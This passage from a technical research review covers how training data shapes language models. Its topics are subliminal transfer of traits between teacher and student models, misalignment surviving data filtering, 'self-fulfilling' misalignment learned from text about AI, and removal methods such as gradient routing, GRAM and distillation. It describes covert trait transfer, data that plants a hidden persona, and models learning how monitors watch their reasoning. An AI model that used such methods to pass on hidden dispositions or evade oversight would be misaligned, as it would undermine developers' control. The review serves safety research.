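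For example, suppose a model has two weights, and owl training changed them by $(3, 1)$. On a list of numbers, the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 2 for each unit increase in the second, so the teacher's output is $3 + 2 = 5$ higher than that of a student with the original weights. Training the student to match it moves the student's weights in the direction $(5, 10)$, which increases the first weight, the one that owl training changed most. A student with different starting weights would differ from the teacher for many reasons unrelated to owls, and its first weight might have a different function, so the theorem would not apply.

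The theorem covers only one small step and does not determine how far the student will move. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a simpler experiment. A teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, and the student copies only extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The student still learns to recognise digits. Its training steps stayed weakly but positively aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, and this alignment contributed to the learning. According to Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, random noise works better than real images as the student's input here because noise exercises more of the network.

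### Students from other base models

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences mostly failed to pass on a trait when the teacher and student had different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Later experiments with more data or many more runs did find some transfer.

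Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same starting weights but had read their pretraining data in a different order, the share fell to 47% and the median gain to 6 points. When the starting weights also differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students trained on the same sequences. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker.

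*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes, in reviewing other work, that prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Transfer through prose is less surprising, because a teacher model's wording can express a preference that any reader of English could learn.

Tang and colleagues also weaken the claim that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters. The main remaining reason to expect little effect in pretraining is the difference in starting weights.

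The risk is greater when a company trains one model on the outputs of another with the same base. Tang and colleagues studied a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently this way, and with less training, than through numbers. Removing animal names from the comparison of the two models' probabilities sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it when the models had the same base.

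Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model did not; it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. The experiment does not test whether a body of facts, such as a laboratory procedure, could pass this way.

### A persona assembled from harmless facts

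Ordinary text can also change a model's disposition in ways that no single document would suggest. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned a model on short biographical facts, such as a person's tastes and background. Each fact was harmless and fitted many people, but together they fitted one notorious historical figure, whom the data never named. The model took on that figure's identity and also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

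This is a case of out-of-context reasoning in which the model infers who is speaking. Each fact slightly favours some characters over others, and the evidence multiplies:

$$\frac{p(c \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{p(c' \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(d_i \mid c)}{p(d_i \mid c')},$$

if the facts $d_i$ are independent given the character. Suppose a model starts out treating the notorious figure as a million times less likely than an ordinary person, and each fact is 1.2 times as likely to be true of the figure. After 90 facts, the figure is 13 times as likely as the ordinary person. Yet no single fact would give a filter a reason to delete it. Models do not literally carry out this calculation, but it shows why the size of each hint is a poor guide to their joint effect.

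A filter can also fail because a response that is right in one context is wrong in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that models could give unsafe or discriminatory answers after fine-tuning on data that was acceptable in its original context. It warns that checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

### Removing visible misbehaviour

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that removing examples of misbehaviour from training made almost no difference to how often models misbehaved afterwards. The student models learned from a misaligned teacher's probabilities on text the students had written. Before each update, a separate model screened the students' answers and discarded the misaligned or incoherent ones, 15% to 20% of the total. After training, the rate of misaligned answers was 39.6% with the screen and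 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure with records of AI agents using software tools. A model instructed to act harmfully produced the records, and the remaining data still caused misalignment after the harmful actions were deleted. The tendency may have survived in the agent's choice of tools or the order in which it used them, but the study did not establish either.

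Filtering sometimes fails simply because a few bad examples remain. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), reducing the share of misaligned medical advice in the fine-tuning data made four models only marginally more honest, and they were still substantially dishonest when very little bad advice was left. Leftover examples could matter more for a disposition than for an obscure fact, because any of them can teach the same general habit.

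Filtering by predicted effect looks more promising. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a model to predict how training data would change another model's behaviour, and filtered the data accordingly. The data were 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed content moderation. On multiple-choice questions, this filter led to the least misalignment in all four models tested, although a conventional classifier tied with it in one. Deleting half the conversations at random was the worst option in three of the four, so the benefit did not come from having less data. On a second test with one model, the filter again did best, but the difference was within the margin of error.

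### Text about misbehaving AI

The training data for language models also includes much writing about AI, including stories about machines that turn on their makers and technical papers about how models might deceive people. If a model learns from this writing how an AI behaves, it may behave that way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline. For one model, they deleted documents that discussed AI or described other intelligent non-humans negatively, which removed 9.3% of the main corpus. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model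 that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned:

| Training text | Scenarios related to the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The figures are the percentage of misaligned choices, and choosing at random would give 50%. The unfiltered model therefore had only a mild preference for the aligned action, and filtering strengthened it considerably. So filtering can change a disposition, at least when much of the relevant text has a recognisable subject. Adding good examples worked much better, even on scenarios that the synthetic documents did not cover. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone, so filtering contributed little once the good examples were included.

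One reason may be that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act in such situations. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. A model trained on these examples learns about the misaligned action and the right response together, much like a model trained on the rewritten documents that Maini and colleagues used.

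The advantage survived further training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless after this training, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which would fit the 4chan results.

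Developers can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding the good examples only in an extra final stage, about 1% of the training, gave a rate of 15.2% after safety training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Average scores on general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

These are short multiple-choice scenarios, and a model that picks the right action in them might still act differently as an agent with real tools. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

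They still see a use for filtering some text about AI, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching. Details of a particular monitoring system are better suited to filtering than a model's general picture of AI, because they are precise and appear in few documents.

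## Training methods that make use of the removed data

A bank that wants to keep race out of its loan decisions can sometimes do better by including race when it fits its model and then averaging the predictions over race than by deleting race first. Researchers have tried something similar with language models. Some train on text about the subject the model should forget, but steer what the model learns from it into weights that they later delete. Others use the text to train the model to do worse on that subject.

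The parallel with fairness is loose, and the papers on these methods do not draw it. Race has its own weight in a regression, but a neural network has no weight reserved for virology, so training has to create the separation. The aims also differ. The bank wants postcode to have its correct weight, even if postcode still reveals something about race. A developer does not want the model to infer virology from ordinary biology, and cancelling the effect of the virology papers does not prevent this.

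### Confining a subject to removable weights

Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights after each batch of text. In gradient routing, the kind of text determines which weights may change. In the simplest form, the update to a weight $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w},$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$ and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The mask $m(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from that text and 0 if it may not.

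Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), a year before Cloud's work on subliminal learning. In one experiment, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove the influence of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They first added extra neurons (the units that make up a layer) to some layers. They then trained the model on all the stories, but on selected words in the forest stories they slowed or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons, so that most of the learning happened in the new ones. Finally, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage.

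When every forest story had a label, filtering produced the model that best resisted relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

The same team also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable neurons made the model much worse at predicting all text, including ordinary web pages. The researchers repaired this with a little fine-tuning, then retrained the model for 20 steps on two of the forget-domain documents that come with WMDP, far fewer than an attacker would use. Its loss on other such documents was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on web pages. Leaving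 the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only lowered the first figure to 0.171, so the removal extended to words that nobody had labelled.

### Why unlabelled text settles in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Labelled text first trains the removable weights to recognise features of the subject. Those weights then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from that text.

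Suppose that predicting a certain virology sentence requires two weights to add up to 1, and only one of them is removable. Training on labelled text has already raised the removable weight to 0.9, while the other, ordinary weight is at 0. Training on unlabelled copies of the sentence then raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so each gains 0.05. Deleting the removable weight leaves only 0.05 of the required 1. If there had been no removable weight during training, the same copies would have raised the ordinary weight to 1. The parallel with the bank is closest here, because postcode also picks up less of race's effect when the model includes race.

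Two further results support this explanation. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the activations, and words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. They also tested DEMix, an older design that uses a separate module for each kind of text and never runs two together. It failed whenever labels were missing. The forest module never ran on unlabelled stories, so it could not absorb anything from them.

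### Tests with missed labels

*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Shilov and colleagues, improves the method by masking the updates to the weights directly, in every layer. The earlier version blocked gradients as they passed through the activations, which also disturbed learning elsewhere in the network. The new version treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
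|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget domain | All | Removable only |
| Labelled retain domain | All but the removable | All but the removable |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule trains the model to manage without the removable weights, which the researchers set to zero at the end.

They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The largest model had 64 million parameters, of which only a few percent were removable. In one run, they left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The unlabelled text therefore had 0.7% of its normal effect, whereas text that a filter misses has its full effect. This figure stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up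 to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

However, the method left the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the model finished training about as good at English as a filtered model was 80% of the way through.

Shilov and colleagues tested which weights unlabelled text affects most. They took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off the masks and measured how strongly new text would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish would mostly change the removable weights, and English would mostly change the ordinary ones. But Spanish would change the ordinary weights nearly as strongly as English would, so the strength of the change cannot fully explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the change also matters.

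A more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The missed labels arose naturally, because articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. The method removed more biology knowledge than a filter that deleted only biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but slowed learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

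Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after either gradient routing or strict filtering, 85 million after the narrower filter, and 13 million after RMU. Gradient routing made the removal cleaner than filtering did, but not noticeably more tamper-resistant. These models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so all the evidence comes from measuring how well they predict text.

### One training run, several models

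A company that deletes the removable weights for the public can keep them for vetted users. Roland and colleagues developed this into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

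where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns from only some. The core learns from every batch of general text, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too, so that the core works with or without the modules.

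Letting the core learn from the sensitive text improves the model on other topics but weakens the forgetting, so how often it does so is a compromise. The paper measures performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. A model that scores 0.5 is as good as the unfiltered one was halfway through training. On children's stories, a core that never learned from the removable topics scored 0.90 on the other topics and 0.69 on the forgotten ones, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 for a core that always learned from them. In the main test on real data, the core learned from half of the sensitive batches.

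The story experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and 48 topics, four of them removable. It compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt (an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions as uncertain as possible) and a simpler way of adding modules. That method trains a model on filtered text, then uses LoRA to add one small set of weights per topic.

| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
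|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA additions | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtering left a score of 0.78 on forgotten topics, presumably because children's stories share most of their language regardless of topic. GRAM matched filtering almost exactly. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

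The pattern was similar in a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

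Roland and colleagues then compared GRAM, filtering and the LoRA method, but not unlearning, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subjects. As with Rathi's filtered models, though, the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues caution in their blog post.

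Larger models also regained less when the researchers fine-tuned them on the removed subjects, partly because every model got the same half a million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the virology text in the smallest model's full training data, but only 0.2% in the largest model's. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each, and a change in procedure made the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model unusually good at the virology it was meant to keep.

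GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in an experiment with a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM scored 0.60 on the forgotten subjects, while filtering and the LoRA method both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. However, the researchers chose which labels to hide at random, and they leave open how well GRAM would work with a real classifier, whose misses would be less random.

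With reliable labels, the LoRA method did about as well as GRAM on the real data and is easier to add to an existing training process. It did worse when several subjects were switched on together, while GRAM's virology score was the same whether one module or all four were on. A developer with good labels therefore has little reason to choose GRAM unless some customers need several sensitive subjects at once.

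Nobody has shown that gradient routing works in pretraining at the scale of the leading models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used it on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but trained only additions to those models and kept their original weights frozen. It is also unclear whether later training in conversation would preserve GRAM's separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

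Removable modules also don't solve the problem of models inferring what was removed. On the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted the work, someone asked whether GRAM would still help once models can derive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, because a company could notice someone feeding a model large amounts of virology material, and because deriving the knowledge takes more computation than recalling it. Only the second reason applies to a model that people can download.

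### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Gradient routing has to be done during training. Developers who already have a fully trained model can instead make it unlearn the subject and then train a new model to imitate it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this removes far more than unlearning alone.

The researchers first tested whether perfect unlearning of a model's behaviour would be enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable. Yet when both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only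 model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

The imitators had the same teacher and behaved in nearly the same way, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The bilingual model could match the teacher through small changes that bypassed its knowledge of Korean but left much of it in place. The model with random weights had no Korean to bypass, and training on the teacher's predictions did little to teach it any. This fits evidence from subliminal learning, where hidden traits passed mostly between models that started from the same weights.

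In practice, a developer has no perfect teacher and has to use an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues tried teachers made with three unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt. Every fresh student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some did nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. A student's resistance depended on the quality of its teacher. In an arithmetic version of the test, where the aim was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right. Its student relearned faster than the others.

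The unlearning step can also harm closely related skills. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. The student then learns from this weakened teacher.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by imitation. The damaged weights are

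$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to erase. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, since the imitation stage can use unlabelled text.

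These tests used models with 100 million and 300 million parameters. On a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, damage and repair slowed relearning of the WMDP subjects but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested a full repair at this size. The method is most attractive to companies that already train smaller models to imitate larger ones, because they would only need to add the unlearning step.

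### Training against the removed documents

The method in *DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi, begins with a filter and then uses some of the deleted documents as examples of what not to learn. The researchers removed medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages, with a broad filter that deleted 20% of all tokens. They kept the most clearly medical quarter of the deleted text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting it:

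$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; B),$$

where $B$ is a batch of the medical documents, $\eta$ is the current step size for ordinary training and $c$ makes the step against medicine larger. The plus sign is the only difference in direction from normal training. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation, although the training program also needs a third to a half more memory.

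They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. This took the following number of tokens, in millions:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
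| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Even with the twentyfold increase at the largest size, the total is only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. An attacker could easily collect that many tokens.

The figures are also far smaller than the 85 million to 92 million tokens that relearning took in the Wikipedia experiment. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles, and the filtered models had to match its performance on articles of the same kind. In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, while the attack and the test both used medical papers, so learning journal style could close part of the gap, as it could in Rathi's test.

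Suppression made less difference to performance on medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model was still worse at these questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than the model with token filtering. Suppression may delay the relearning of medical language more than the relearning of medical facts. The researchers suggest combining suppression with token filtering, but they have not tried this.

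Performance on biology fell moderately. Before any fine-tuning, the largest suppressed model's loss on correct answers to biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for document filtering and 1.01 higher for token filtering. On medical questions, the suppressed model's loss was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's.

That harm depended heavily on whether the ordinary steps and the steps against medicine shared running averages of recent gradients, which training programs use to decide how far to move each weight. Sharing the averages raised the smallest model's loss on biology abstracts by 25.6, compared with 0.57 when they were separate. It also raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but this apparent success vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the shared version was no harder to retrain than the separate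 one.

It is still unclear why suppression slows relearning. The effect fits the finding by Rosati and colleagues that relearning speed depends on more than the information a model contains, since the suppressed and filtered models had trained normally on the same retained text. The effect's growth with model size is promising but uncertain, because the researchers pretrained each model only once and used weaker suppression at the largest size. Classifier errors could also do more harm than in ordinary filtering. If the classifier wrongly labels a biology article as clearly medical, the model trains against the article as well as losing the chance to learn from it.
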